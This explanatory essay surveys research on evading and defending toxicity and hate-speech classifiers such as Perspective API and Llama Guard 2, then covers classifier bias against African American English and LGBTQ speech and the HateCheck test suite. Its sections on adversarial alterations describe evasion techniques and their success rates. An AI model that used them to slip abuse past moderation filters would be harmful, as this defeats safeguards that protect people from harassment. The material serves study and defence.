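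In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (2017), Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues took nine abusive phrases about climate change, Brexit and the US election from Jigsaw's examples on the Perspective website. Perspective gave the phrases toxicity scores between 79% and 91%. The researchers misspelled the abusive words or broke them up with punctuation or spaces, and tried different versions until the score fell. They had no access to the model or its training data.

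The altered phrases scored between 2% and 20%. In the best-known example, a comment about climate change called anyone who disagreed "an idiot". Misspelling that word by one letter cut the score from 84% to 20%.

The researchers also negated the insults and found the opposite error, with Perspective still giving the negated phrases high scores. "It's stupid and wrong" scored 89%, and "It's not stupid and wrong" scored 83%. All nine negated phrases scored between 65% and 84%. At Coral's default threshold of 0.8, four of them would have triggered a warning, while none of the nine disguised insults would have.

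Perspective gave most misspelled and random words a score of 34%, which suggests that it had a default score for words it did not recognize, including misspelled insults. A misspelling that lowered the score of one phrase also tended to lower the scores of other phrases that used it, so the weakness was in how the system handled the word, regardless of the surrounding sentence.

Nine phrases are enough to show that a failure is possible, but too few to show how common it is. The researchers were looking for alterations that worked, and they noted that Perspective did somewhat better on random misspellings of abusive words. They didn't ask readers whether the altered phrases were still insulting, though there is little doubt that a phrase with one letter out of place still is.

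Jigsaw welcomed the findings and invited academics to help find the system's shortcomings, according to the BBC's *Google's troll-hunting AI fooled by typos*. Pete Burnap, a computer scientist at Cardiff University, told the BBC that Jigsaw would probably add such examples to its training data.

### How the same phrases scored later

*Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks* (Rodriguez and Rojas–Galeano, 2018) compared Perspective's scores from February and September 2017. By September, abusive comments from Jigsaw's site scored higher and their negated versions scored lower, though still above 50%.

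Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues ran the nine altered phrases from the Washington test through Perspective again in 2018 for *All You Need is "Love"*. Ye, Le and Lee rescored two of the phrases in 2022 for *NoisyHate* (2023).

| | Original phrase, 2017 | Altered phrase, 2017 | Altered phrase, 2018 | Altered phrase, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment containing "idiot" | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
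| Comment containing "moron" | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.86 |

HIIT's *Hate speech detecting AIs are fools for "love"*, an account from a Finnish research institute, describes Perspective as resilient to simple typos by 2018. This is generous, because although all nine scores had risen, they ranged from 0.38 to 0.94, and only three were above 0.8. Higher scores on published examples are also weak evidence of general robustness, because a developer can train a model on them. When Gröndahl and colleagues combined two other kinds of alteration, all nine phrases scored 0.37 or lower, and Perspective labelled scores below 0.40 "unlikely to be considered toxic".

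### Seven detectors and six alterations

Gröndahl and colleagues mainly tested seven hate speech detectors from earlier research. Two used characters as input and five used words. The researchers altered the hateful texts in each detector's test set in six ways. Two changed the words themselves (typos, and digits in place of letters), two changed the boundaries between words, and two added between 10 and 50 unrelated words.

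They scored the detectors with F1, which combines precision (P), the share of flagged texts that really are hateful, with recall (R), the share of hateful texts that the detector catches:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that catches nothing. The table gives the results for one detector of each type. "Retrained" means the researchers added altered copies of the training texts, with their original labels, to the training data and trained the detector again.

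| F1 on hateful texts | Character-based | Character-based, retrained | Word-based | Word-based, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.75 | – | 0.70 | – |
| Typos | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| Digits for letters | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| Word boundaries added | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Word boundaries removed | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Common words added | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

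A word-based detector has a fixed vocabulary and treats every word outside it as the same unknown word. Without word boundaries, a whole comment becomes one unknown word, so the result no longer depends on what the comment says. All five word-based detectors had an F1 of 0.01 or less in this condition. A character-based detector uses short runs of letters, most of which survive a typo. The two types were trained on different data (Wikipedia comments and tweets), which could also affect their scores, but the gap is so large and regular that the data is unlikely to explain it.

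Added words make both types of classifier less accurate. A hateful sentence stays hateful when its author adds something pleasant, but a classifier scores the text as a whole, so enough harmless words can outweigh the abuse. Gröndahl and colleagues argue that systems should look for any hateful material in a text rather than decide which class the text most resembles. A keyword list already does this, but it ignores context. Perspective showed a similar weakness in 2018, when adding a swear word to "You are great" raised its toxicity score from 0.03 to 0.82.

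These models are old, so the figures are weak evidence about current filters. The study involved no human subjects. The researchers relied on psychology findings that people can read words with swapped middle letters, and assumed that readers would make the effort to decipher other misspellings.

### How to build and score a robustness test

Later researchers made the procedure more systematic. A tester starts with abusive texts that the classifier flags correctly, because altering a text it already misses cannot reveal a new error. In *TCAB*, Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained three language models, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, on three collections of toxic comments and applied this rule to them. Twelve automatic methods then altered each text until the model changed its answer, with a limit of 500 attempts per text.

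The tester next asks people whether the altered text still means the same thing. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) calls an alteration valid if people would still give the text its original label. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) criticises studies that ask only how similar the two texts are. It proposes asking people directly whether the change preserved the meaning, and keeping an alteration only if the average answer is at least "agree".

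Two figures then describe the result. If a test has N abusive texts, the classifier catches C of them before alteration, and F of those C decisions flip, then:

Accuracy before = C / N

Attack success rate = F / C

Accuracy after = (C − F) / N

In an invented example, a classifier catches 900 of 1,000 abusive comments, then misses 450 of those 900 after a tester alters them. The tester's success rate is 50%, and the classifier's accuracy falls from 90% to 45%. Human readers then find that 90 of the 450 missed comments are no longer abusive. Only the other 360 are real errors, so the corrected success rate is 40% and the corrected accuracy is 54%. A weaker classifier that catches 500 comments and misses 50 of them after alteration also ends at 45% accuracy, the same as the first classifier before correction, but the tester's success rate is only 10%. The success rate alone would make the weaker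 classifier look much better, so a tester should report both figures.

Such a test proves little unless people check that the altered text still fits its original label, because the classifier's new answer may be correct. One method in Asthana and colleagues' collection replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic" in a film review. The model switched from negative to positive, and the software counted this as a successful attack. When the researchers asked people to rate 5,581 altered texts, only about half of the altered reviews and climate tweets kept their original label, compared with about 81% of the abusive comments. Some of the remaining 19% may have been borderline before they were altered.

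Readers also reject some alterations that real users write. Ye and colleagues collected misspellings from social media, put them into 2,120 comments and had five people judge each one. After they removed ratings from people who could not find the altered word, 1,707 comments remained, and raters accepted 78.4% of them. Raters rejected more than 30% of the comments in which letters were missing or replaced by symbols. Heavier alterations make an insult harder for people to read as well as harder for a classifier to recognise.

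### Characters, words and whole sentences

Software can change characters in a text without understanding it, and can often reverse the changes. People can also write misspelled test cases by hand, as they did for HateCheck's spelling tests and for adversarially written datasets.

Replacing a word with another real word is harder than misspelling it, because the substitute has to keep the meaning, but it leaves a spell-checker nothing to correct. In Asthana and colleagues' tests on comments from news sites, the best character-level method fooled the models on 99% of texts and the best word-level method on 98%. On comments from Wikipedia, the rates were 79% and 82%. The two kinds of change are therefore about equally effective when software can try hundreds of versions, though these rates were measured before the human check.

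Rewriting a whole sentence can remove every abusive word and leave the abuse only implied. This change is the hardest to defend against, and also the hardest to automate and check, since two readers may disagree about what the new sentence implies. *Harder to Defend* (2026) tested large language models as detectors of Chinese-language abuse, and making the abuse implicit increased misses far more than disguising its spelling did. Outside audits have also tested altered messages, including a 2025 audit of Twitch's chat filter.

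### Restoring the text before scoring

A platform can try to undo disguised spelling in a comment before scoring it. Rodriguez and Rojas–Galeano tested this on 24 comments from Perspective's website, generating 1,000 versions of each with lighter disguise and 1,000 with heavier disguise. Without this step, Perspective gave an average score of about 0.5 or less to 18 of the 24 comments with lighter disguise and to 22 with heavier disguise.

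The researchers then put a filter in front of Perspective. It searched each comment for approximate matches to a list of toxic terms and replaced each match with the normal spelling. At the lighter level, the average score returned to within 0.03 of the original for all but three comments. At the heavier level there were four exceptions, and the worst fell short by 0.26.

The result looks better than it would in practice, because the researchers had taken the list of terms from the same 24 comments. Developers of a real filter do not know in advance which words to look for. The extra step also nearly doubled the processing time.

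A second filter handled negated insults by deleting phrases such as "not idiots". This reduced one score from 86% to 25%, and most of the others fell below 50%. But the filter leaves a broken sentence, and it would also delete a sarcastic "not idiots" meant as an insult.

A spell-checker needs no list of insults, but it makes more mistakes. Ye and colleagues tested four spell-checkers on misspellings by real users, and the spell-checkers restored between 58% and 76% of the words. The results depended heavily on the type of disguise. Google's tool corrected 95% of the words with capital letters chosen to add a second meaning, but only 32% of those with symbols in place of letters. Hosseini and colleagues also warned that spell-checking may increase false alarms, since it can change an unfamiliar but harmless word into an insult.

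Restoration has since become a research task of its own. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) tests whether models can classify disguised Korean text, restore its normal spelling, and rewrite abusive text without the abuse. The dataset includes both neutral and toxic texts in disguised form, so a model cannot do well by treating every odd spelling as abuse.

### Models that use characters or bytes

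Another defence is to avoid a fixed vocabulary. BERT splits text into words and fragments from a list, and a misspelling can break a familiar word into fragments that are of little use to the model. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that works on bytes, the units in which computers store text. At each position, the model scores blocks of one to four bytes and combines them in proportion to their scores. During training, it learns which blocks are useful.

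The researchers tested the byte-based model on Civil Comments, replacing between 0% and 50% of the letters at random with lookalikes. On unaltered comments, it performed about as well as the older Perspective and two other models. Every model got worse when letters were replaced, but the byte-based model did better than the others at every replacement level. After further training on comments with 30% of the letters replaced, its AUC on such comments returned to its original level of about 0.86. A model with a fixed vocabulary remained about 2 points below its original level after the same training.

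Lees and colleagues say they designed this test to compare models, not to reproduce what real users write. Some replacements removed a vowel, so even people might not have been able to read all the text at the highest levels.

The new byte-based model did slightly worse on ordinary English comments, with an AUC of 0.977, compared with 0.982 for a BERT model that Jigsaw had pretrained on its own collection of comments. Processing bytes is also slower, because a text has many more bytes than words. The researchers had to shorten the sequence inside the model and remove part of the network to make it fast enough for live use.

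On 9 December 2021, Jigsaw launched a larger version for ten languages that were new to Perspective. English and the other existing languages stayed on their old models at the time, so something else must have improved the English scores in 2018. Jigsaw has since said that Perspective uses the byte-based design.

Better handling of misspellings did not remove bias. On template sentences in Korean and Japanese, the BPSN AUC for the words meaning "homosexual" was 0.5 or lower, which is no better than chance.

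### Training on altered examples

In adversarial training, developers alter some of the training texts but keep the original labels, so the model learns to classify misspelled insults as insults. In Gröndahl and colleagues' study, this restored most of the performance lost to typos. It gave word-based detectors almost no help when the spaces between words were removed, because each altered comment became a new unknown word.

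Hosseini and colleagues doubted that anyone could train a model on every variant of every word, but that may not be necessary. In *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*, Bespalov and colleagues (2023) found that training on altered text also helped against kinds of alteration absent from the training data. Before this training, their attack had fooled some detectors more than 98% of the time.

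Hosseini and colleagues also suggested temporarily blocking users whose comments repeatedly fail the filter, since evading it usually takes several attempts. Asthana and colleagues trained a separate model to recognise altered text. The model was right 91.7% of the time on average, but it cannot replace a toxicity score because people also misspell harmless words.

### Silencing parts of the model

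More recent research has tried to locate the weakness inside the classifiers. BERT and similar models consist of layers, each with several attention heads, small components that determine how much the model's representation of one word draws on the others. Researchers trained BERT and RoBERTa on Civil Comments and on ToxiGen, a collection of model-written sentences about minority groups. They then used the classifiers' internal calculations to find word substitutions that changed their classifications. This method requires full access to the model, which ordinary platform users do not have.

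To find the heads responsible, the researchers switched off one head at a time and checked whether the model recovered the right answer. In RoBERTa trained on Civil Comments, switching off a single head raised accuracy on altered texts by 70.4 percentage points. The gain was almost the same on examples the researchers had not used to choose the head. They then compared switching off two heads with two kinds of adversarial training. One added altered texts to the training data, and the other disturbed the model's internal word representations during training.

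| RoBERTa's accuracy | Civil Comments, unaltered | Civil Comments, altered | ToxiGen, unaltered | ToxiGen, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.5% | 0% | 86.2% | 0% |
| Two heads silenced | 93.9% | 73.1% | 85.5% | 29.8% |
| Altered texts added to training | 83.6% | 59.1% | 86.5% | 58.9% |
| Representations disturbed in training | 94.9% | 69.0% | 86.9% | 38.7% |

Accuracy on altered texts starts at zero because the researchers kept only the alterations that made the model misclassify the text. On Civil Comments, silencing heads appears to be the most effective defence and to reduce ordinary accuracy only slightly, while adding altered texts to the training data reduced it by almost 11 points. On ToxiGen, adding altered texts worked best and did not reduce ordinary accuracy. Disturbing the representations gave unstable results on Civil Comments, where accuracy on altered texts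 fell from 69.0% to 12.4% after one more round of training.

The large gain on Civil Comments greatly overstates how much the method helps against disguised abuse, because the great majority of the altered texts were harmless comments that the attack had made look toxic. When the researchers varied the mix, silencing two heads raised accuracy by 87 points if 10% of the altered comments were toxic, but by only 10 points if 90% were. These figures imply a gain of about 97 points on harmless comments and almost none on toxic ones.

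The same calculation for unaltered text shows that the share of toxic comments the model caught fell by roughly 40 percentage points. Overall accuracy barely fell because only about 8% of the comments were toxic. The silenced heads had provided much of the model's ability to recognise abuse. A platform that used this repair would wrongly flag fewer harmless comments but let through many plain insults. On ToxiGen, the repair did help the model detect disguised abuse, with an implied gain of about 40 points on toxic texts.

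The researchers also tested Llama Guard 2, a larger safety classifier from Meta, on ToxiGen. Alterations designed for BERT or RoBERTa fooled it in less than 15% of cases, but those designed for Llama Guard 2 fooled it in 80%. Silencing one head raised its accuracy on altered texts from 3.3% to 40.6%. The researchers did not measure how much this reduced its accuracy on unaltered texts.

They then split the results by the group each text mentioned, as a bias test does. The gain from silencing heads ranged from 9.8 points for ToxiGen sentences about Chinese people to 100 points for Civil Comments texts about people with intellectual or learning disabilities, though the 100-point figure comes from fewer than 30 comments. In ToxiGen, texts about disabled people had some of the smallest gains.

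A defence that works well on average can leave abuse of particular groups undetected. But on Civil Comments, a group can show a large gain because most of the altered comments about it were harmless. To compare protection between groups, a tester would have to report results for toxic and harmless texts separately for each group, as Borkan and colleagues did for bias with BNSP and BPSN AUC.

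## Bias against African American English and drag queens' tweets

Jigsaw's tests measured bias in how a classifier treats text about a group. A classifier can also penalise the way members of a group write, even when the text mentions no group. African American English (AAE) is a dialect common among Black Americans, though not all of them use it and some other people do. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) compared Perspective's scores for equivalent sentences in AAE and general American English. "I saw him yesterday" scored 6%, while "I saw his ass yesterday", which AAE speakers understand as equally harmless, scored 95%.

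Swapping identity terms cannot detect this kind of bias, because neither sentence contains one. A tester could translate sentences from one dialect to the other, but would need fluent speakers to confirm that the tone had not changed. In 2019, two research teams instead compared large numbers of real tweets.

### How software inferred the dialect

Twitter accounts rarely state the user's race, so both teams used a model that Su Lin Blodgett, Lisa Green and Brendan O'Connor published in 2016. Its developers matched the locations of tens of millions of US tweets with census figures for the surrounding neighbourhood. They identified words associated with Black, white, Hispanic and Asian populations, and trained the model to estimate how much of a tweet's language belongs to each category.

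In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) selected users whose tweets averaged at least 80% in the model's Black or white category. This gave them 1.1 million "black-aligned" and 14.5 million "white-aligned" tweets. They chose these names because the model classifies language and the users' race is unknown.

### How often classifiers flagged each group of tweets

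Davidson and colleagues trained a simple word-based classifier on each of five collections of labelled tweets. They ran all five classifiers on repeated random samples of 1,000 black-aligned and 1,000 white-aligned tweets.

| Training data | Label | Black-aligned tweets flagged | White-aligned tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, labelled by researchers | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| 2016, labelled by activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% |
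| 2017, labelled by crowdworkers | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 2017, labelled by crowdworkers | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| 2017, labelled by researchers | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| 2018, labelled by crowdworkers | Hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| 2018, labelled by crowdworkers | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |

The main exception was racism. The two classifiers with that label applied it to at most 0.3% of tweets. Most of their training examples of racism were anti-Muslim, so they had little basis for recognising other kinds.

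Nobody had labelled the sampled tweets for abuse, so these figures are not false positive rates. They are evidence of bias only if black-aligned tweets contain no more abuse than white-aligned ones. The researchers expected white-aligned tweets to contain more hate speech, since African Americans are often its targets, but did not test this.

Sap and colleagues measured false positive rates by training neural networks on the two collections labelled by crowdworkers and testing them on tweets held back from training. The labels in the 2017 collection are "hate speech", "offensive" and "none", and those in the 2018 collection are "hateful", "abusive", "spam" and "none".

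| | 2017 data, AAE | 2017 data, white-aligned | 2018 data, AAE | 2018 data, white-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly labelled offensive (2017) or abusive (2018) | 46.3% | 9.0% | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Wrongly labelled "none" | 1.1% | 7.9% | 4.2% | 30.5% |
| Accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% | 81.4% | 82.7% |

The 2017 classifier labelled almost half of the AAE tweets that raters had judged not offensive as offensive. It also missed a larger share of the hateful and offensive tweets in white-aligned English than in AAE. Yet its accuracy was higher on AAE, probably because raters had labelled most of the AAE tweets offensive and the classifier usually agreed with them. A company that compared only accuracy would conclude that the classifier worked better for AAE speakers.

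The 46.3% figure is imprecise because it is based on few tweets. Raters labelled 77% of the 2017 tweets offensive, which leaves roughly 840 others in the test set, and only some of those were in AAE. The denominator also includes tweets labelled as hate speech, so it is not limited to harmless tweets. But the 2018 collection is four times as large and has the same pattern.

The evidence about Perspective itself is weaker. In December 2018, Sap and colleagues found correlations of 0.31 and 0.45 between AAE and Perspective's toxicity scores in the two labelled collections, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Among random tweets, the correlation was only 0.06. The labelled collections contain unusually many slurs and swear words because their creators searched for them. Perspective may therefore have scored most everyday AAE tweets much like other tweets, and given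 high scores mainly to those containing particular words.

### Telling raters the likely dialect

To find out how much of the bias came from the labels, Sap and colleagues ran an experiment with paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small tasks. They chose 1,351 tweets from the two collections and obtained five ratings of each tweet under each of three conditions. One group of workers saw only the tweet, another also saw the dialect the software had inferred, and a third saw the tweet and the author's likely race. The workers judged whether each tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone.

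| Answers about AAE tweets | Tweet only | With likely dialect | With likely race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive to anyone: yes | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Offensive to anyone: maybe | 25.1% | 22.7% | 28.4% |
| Offensive to anyone: no | 32.3% | 44.1% | 41.4% |
| Offensive to you: yes | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information made workers less likely to call an AAE tweet potentially offensive to anyone. Only the information about race had a statistically significant effect on whether workers said the tweet offended them personally.

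Workers who saw the dialect or race also read that certain words, including "n*gga" and the suffix "-ass", are harmless in AAE or when Black people use them. Some may have followed this guidance, so the experiment cannot show how much the dialect label would have changed the ratings without it. About three-quarters of the workers were white, and some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment also doesn't establish which ratings were correct. It does show that a tweet's rating depends partly on what the rater knows about its author, and the raters who labelled the original collections usually knew nothing about the authors.

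The workers who labelled the 2018 collection may not have known African American English. Davidson and colleagues note that 48% of them were in Venezuela, and that the collection's creators had not considered whether this affected the labels.

### How biased labels can hide a biased classifier

If raters wrongly label a harmless text abusive, a classifier that flags it counts as correct. A classifier can therefore pass a fairness test by repeating the raters' mistakes.

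Suppose a test contains 1,000 AAE tweets, of which 800 are harmless and 200 are abusive. Raters who don't know the dialect mistakenly label 200 of the harmless tweets as abusive and label the rest correctly. Classifier A matches all of the raters' labels, while classifier B judges every tweet correctly.

| Invented figures for AAE tweets | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless tweets flagged, according to the raters' labels | 0 of 600 (0%) | 0 of 600 (0%) |
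| Abusive tweets missed, according to the raters' labels | 0 of 400 (0%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |
| Harmless tweets actually flagged | 200 of 800 (25%) | 0 of 800 (0%) |
| Abusive tweets actually missed | 0 of 200 (0%) | 0 of 200 (0%) |

If the raters also labelled another 1,000 tweets in general American English without mistakes, and both classifiers matched those labels, A would appear perfectly fair, while B would appear to miss half of the abuse in AAE. A developer who relied on these test results would choose A, which wrongly flags a quarter of harmless AAE tweets. Jigsaw's subgroup measures would not reveal the problem, since they compare scores with the same labels.

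This also affects the 46.3% figure, which Sap and colleagues calculated with the original labels. It leaves out harmless tweets that raters had called offensive. If the classifier flagged most of those too, as seems likely, the true rate was higher. Comparing flag rates avoids the problem because it needs no abuse labels, but it relies on an assumption about how much abuse each group writes. Neither method is enough without independent evidence, such as new labels from people who know the dialect.

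### Drag queens and white nationalists

Some people deliberately use words that would be insults in another setting. A reclaimed slur is a slur that members of the group it targets use without hostile intent. Linguists call an insult "mock impoliteness" when the context cancels its effect. *Accounting for Offensive Speech as a Practice of Resistance* (Díaz, Amironesei and colleagues, 2022) describes mock impoliteness as a way for LGBTQ people to bond and to build "a thick skin" against outside hostility. One of its examples is a tweet by the drag queen Darienne Lake about another performer, which begins "So proud of this bitch."

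Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021), in *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, used Perspective to score about 114,000 tweets by prominent US drag queens and by white nationalists. Toxicity levels ranged from about 17% to 38% for the drag queens' accounts and from about 21% to 29% for the white nationalists' accounts. Many drag queens scored higher than white nationalists, though some scored lower than all of them.

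The researchers also read tweets to see why the scores were high. Perspective often scored conventionally offensive words as toxic even when they had a different meaning among LGBTQ people. Neutral words raised scores too. On their own, "gay", "lesbian" and "queer" scored about 76%, 61% and 51%. Drag queens have more reason than most people to write these words, so part of the difference may be the identity-term bias that Jigsaw had already found.

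*Language of White Supremacy*, from ADL, a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism and other hatred, helps explain the white nationalists' scores. It reports that white supremacists use little profanity in their online conversations, and recommends that platforms give profanity less weight. Toxicity scores are the wrong measure for finding hate speech because toxicity includes rudeness, so a politely worded argument for racial separation can score low while a friendly insult scores high.

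The account figures also can't show how many tweets a platform would have removed. An account at 38% could contain many tweets with moderate scores or a few with very high scores, and only the very high scores would exceed a threshold such as Coral's 0.8. The comparison is good evidence that Perspective scored some harmless speech higher than some hateful speech, but it does not give a false positive rate.

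### Whether profanity explains the difference

One objection to the dialect studies is that the classifiers react to swearing, which is more common in black-aligned tweets. Davidson and colleagues found "n*gga" in about 2.25% of black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones, and "bitch" in 1.7% and 0.5%.

Davidson and colleagues tested the objection by comparing only tweets that contained the same word. The gaps usually shrank, and a few reversed. Among tweets with "n*gga", the classifier trained on the 2017 crowdworkers' labels labelled 57.8% of the black-aligned ones and 64.5% of the white-aligned ones as hate speech. It labelled nearly all the rest offensive. The largest remaining gap was for "bitch" in the classifier trained on the 2018 data, which labelled 7.4% of black-aligned tweets and 2.7% of white-aligned ones as hate speech. They conclude that the bias tends to persist.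 But for these two words, several of the classifiers flagged almost every tweet, so the rates for the two groups could hardly differ.

The two words still cannot explain most of the overall gap. The classifier trained on the 2017 crowdworkers' labels flagged 22.2% of all black-aligned tweets as hateful or offensive and 8.4% of white-aligned ones, a difference of 13.8 percentage points. Even if it flagged every tweet containing either word, the two words would account for at most 3.3 points, about a quarter of the gap. Other swear words could account for more. Sap and colleagues removed tweets containing each word in turn, and almost all the correlations between AAE and the abuse labels remained. The exception was the "hateful" label in the 2018 collection, whose correlation fell from 0.14 to 0.05 without "n*gga" and its plural. Because they removed only one word at a time, their test does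 not rule out a combined effect of many words.

The bias may also come from how classifiers treat profanity. If "his ass" means "him", a classifier that penalises the phrase penalises the dialect, and excluding such phrases from the comparison would hide that bias. Whether the flag is an error depends on the site's rule. Flagging the phrase may be correct on a children's site that bans all swearing, but it is plainly wrong under a rule against hate speech.

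### Errors in detecting dialect

The dialect model can also be wrong. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that it may identify AAE partly by the same words that the classifiers associate with abuse. This would be more serious than random mistakes, because the tweets it selected as black-aligned would be especially likely to be flagged.

Sap and colleagues ran their classifiers on 5.4 million tweets from 4,132 people who had reported their own race in a survey, including 374 African Americans. The classifier trained on the 2017 data gave African Americans' tweets an average probability of 20.0% of being offensive, 1.5 times the 13.5% it gave white people's tweets. When the researchers used inferred dialect on a different collection, the figures were 38.7% and 18.5%, or about twice as high.

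The gap therefore doesn't depend entirely on the dialect model. It should be smaller when researchers group authors by race, because many African Americans write some or all of their tweets in general American English. The overlap in words could be another reason for the smaller gap, and these results can't separate the two explanations.

### Whether a classifier can know who is speaking

Perspective received only the text, so it had no direct way to tell a drag queen joking with a friend from a stranger harassing her. A human rater who sees only the tweet has the same difficulty. The missing context explains many of the errors, but it doesn't lessen the harm to people whose posts are removed.

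Giving the classifier more information would help only in some cases. Davidson and colleagues ask what a platform should do when a white user calls a Black user "n*gga", and whether the two users' relationship should matter. A platform could infer race from dialect, but it would then apply different rules to people based on a guess. Díaz and colleagues argue that offence depends on the relations between the writer, the recipient, the people named and everyone else who sees the text. On Twitter, a joke meant for friends can reach strangers who don't know the context.

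Even knowing that both people accept an insult is not enough to tell whether it is harmless. Díaz and colleagues point out that two homophobic users might agree to exchange anti-gay slurs. A newcomer to the drag community might mistake mock impoliteness for malice.

Members of the targeted group may also disagree about a word. Boicel (2024), in *Using LLMs to Moderate Content*, gives the example of The Slants, an Asian American rock band that won a US Supreme Court case for the right to register its name, a slur, as a trademark. Many Asian American organisations disagreed with the ruling. Raters from the group can have knowledge that others lack, but they may not agree on a single correct label.

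### Changing the raters, the labels and the data

The two 2016 collections in Davidson and colleagues' study allow a rough comparison of raters. Researchers labelled the first collection. For the second, feminist and anti-racism activists relabelled 2,876 of the same tweets and labelled some new ones. The classifier trained on the activists' labels flagged far fewer tweets as sexist, and the gap between the rates at which black-aligned and white-aligned tweets were flagged fell from 3.5 to 1.1 percentage points. But it flagged black-aligned tweets at twice the rate of white-aligned ones, up from 1.7 times. The collections only partly overlapped, so the change in raters may not be the cause of these differences.

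Raters from groups that often face harassment may flag more comments than other raters do. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* surveyed 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and the message board 4chan. LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a random comment toxic. They may still accept reclaimed slurs from friends, since most comments on those sites come from strangers.

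The usual way to settle disagreement between raters is a majority vote, which Sap and colleagues used for the 2017 collection. If two raters who don't know AAE call a tweet offensive and a third who speaks it disagrees, the classifier is trained only on the label "offensive". A developer can instead keep the separate answers and predict how different people would judge the text. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification*, tuning the model to individuals improved accuracy by 86% on average. This suits a filter that each reader sets for their own feed, but a platform deciding whether a post stays up for everyone still has to choose whose judgement to follow.

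Another option is to add a label between hate speech and harmless text, as the 2017 crowdworker collection does with "offensive". Davidson and colleagues expect that without it, the classifier trained on the raters' labels would have classified many more tweets as hate speech. The extra label protects AAE speakers only if the platform treats offensive posts more leniently than hateful ones.

Relabelling the tweets also doesn't change which tweets were collected. AAE was over-represented in the 2017 collection because its creators searched for terms from a hate speech lexicon, and some of those terms were common in AAE. Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020), in *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling*, found that certain topics in the 2018 collection were both disproportionately associated with AAE and often labelled abusive. A classifier trained on such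 data could learn to treat a topic as a sign of abuse, as Jigsaw's model did with the word "gay".

### Language models and reclaimed slurs

A written policy could give a language model the same guidance that workers received in the dialect experiment, for instance that "-ass" is harmless in AAE. Adding this guidance would be much quicker than relabelling 100,000 tweets, but the model would still have to recognise the dialect and judge who was speaking to whom.

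USC Viterbi's *Flagged for Being Queer* (2024) describes a study by USC computer scientists Dorn and Kezar in which language models routinely mislabelled queer and non-binary people's speech as harmful, particularly when it contained reclaimed slurs. In tests also published in 2024, Boicel tried racial slurs on OpenAI's GPT-4 and found that it treated groups differently. A quotation from Malcolm X containing the N-word produced a content warning with no explanation, while slurs against Asian people produced fewer warnings. She calls her experiments "not scientific", and they tested a chatbot together with its safety filters, so they cannot show which part was responsible for the difference.

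Both tests used models that are now old, and neither measured false positive rates on AAE. Testing a current model for dialect bias would require harmless and abusive posts in both AAE and general American English, labeled by people who know the dialect. It would also require running the model with and without information about the speaker, to show whether errors come from misinterpreting the dialect or from a lack of context.

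## HateCheck and tests of single abilities

Researchers usually test a hate speech classifier on held-out data. They collect and label posts, train the classifier on most of them and measure how well it labels the rest. The held-out posts come from the same sites and keyword searches as the training posts and are labeled by the same raters, so both sets have the same gaps and biases. This helps explain how Jigsaw's early model did well on its test data despite its bias against the word "gay".

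A single score also doesn't show which texts a classifier gets wrong. In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) trained one BERT model on each of the two crowdworker collections from the dialect studies. On held-out tweets, the two models had almost the same macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless texts), at 0.708 and 0.703. But on test sentences about disabled people, one model was right 71% of the time and the other 37%.

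In functional testing, software engineers check each thing a program should do separately, using inputs whose correct output they know. They don't need to see the code. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted the method to language models and called it CheckList. In one user study, people with CheckList wrote twice as many tests as people without it and found almost three times as many bugs. In another, a company team used it to find new bugs in a commercial model that the team had already tested extensively.

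HateCheck applies this method to hate speech. It consists of 3,728 short texts divided into 29 tests, each checking one ability, such as recognising a threat or handling negation.

### How the researchers built HateCheck

Röttger and colleagues interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations that work on online hate, and asked what moderation systems get wrong. Several worried about counter-speech, because systems flag people who quote a hateful remark to criticise it. Other ideas for tests came from earlier research. For example, Hosseini and colleagues had found that Perspective gave high scores to negated insults, which was one reason to test negation.

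HateCheck started from a list of 59 abilities and kept those that could be tested with a single English text that had a clear correct label. It left out humour because people disagree about when a joke is hateful. Of the 29 remaining tests, 18 contain hateful texts and 11 contain harmless ones. HateCheck counts only attacks on protected groups as hate speech, so some of the "harmless" texts are rude, such as "You make me sick".

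Each harmless text closely contrasts with a hateful one. For instance, "I love immigrants" differs by one word from "I hate immigrants". The researchers wrote 460 templates with a blank for a group or a slur, much like Jigsaw's template sentences, and generated 3,495 cases from them. They wrote another 406 individually. The templates cover seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants.

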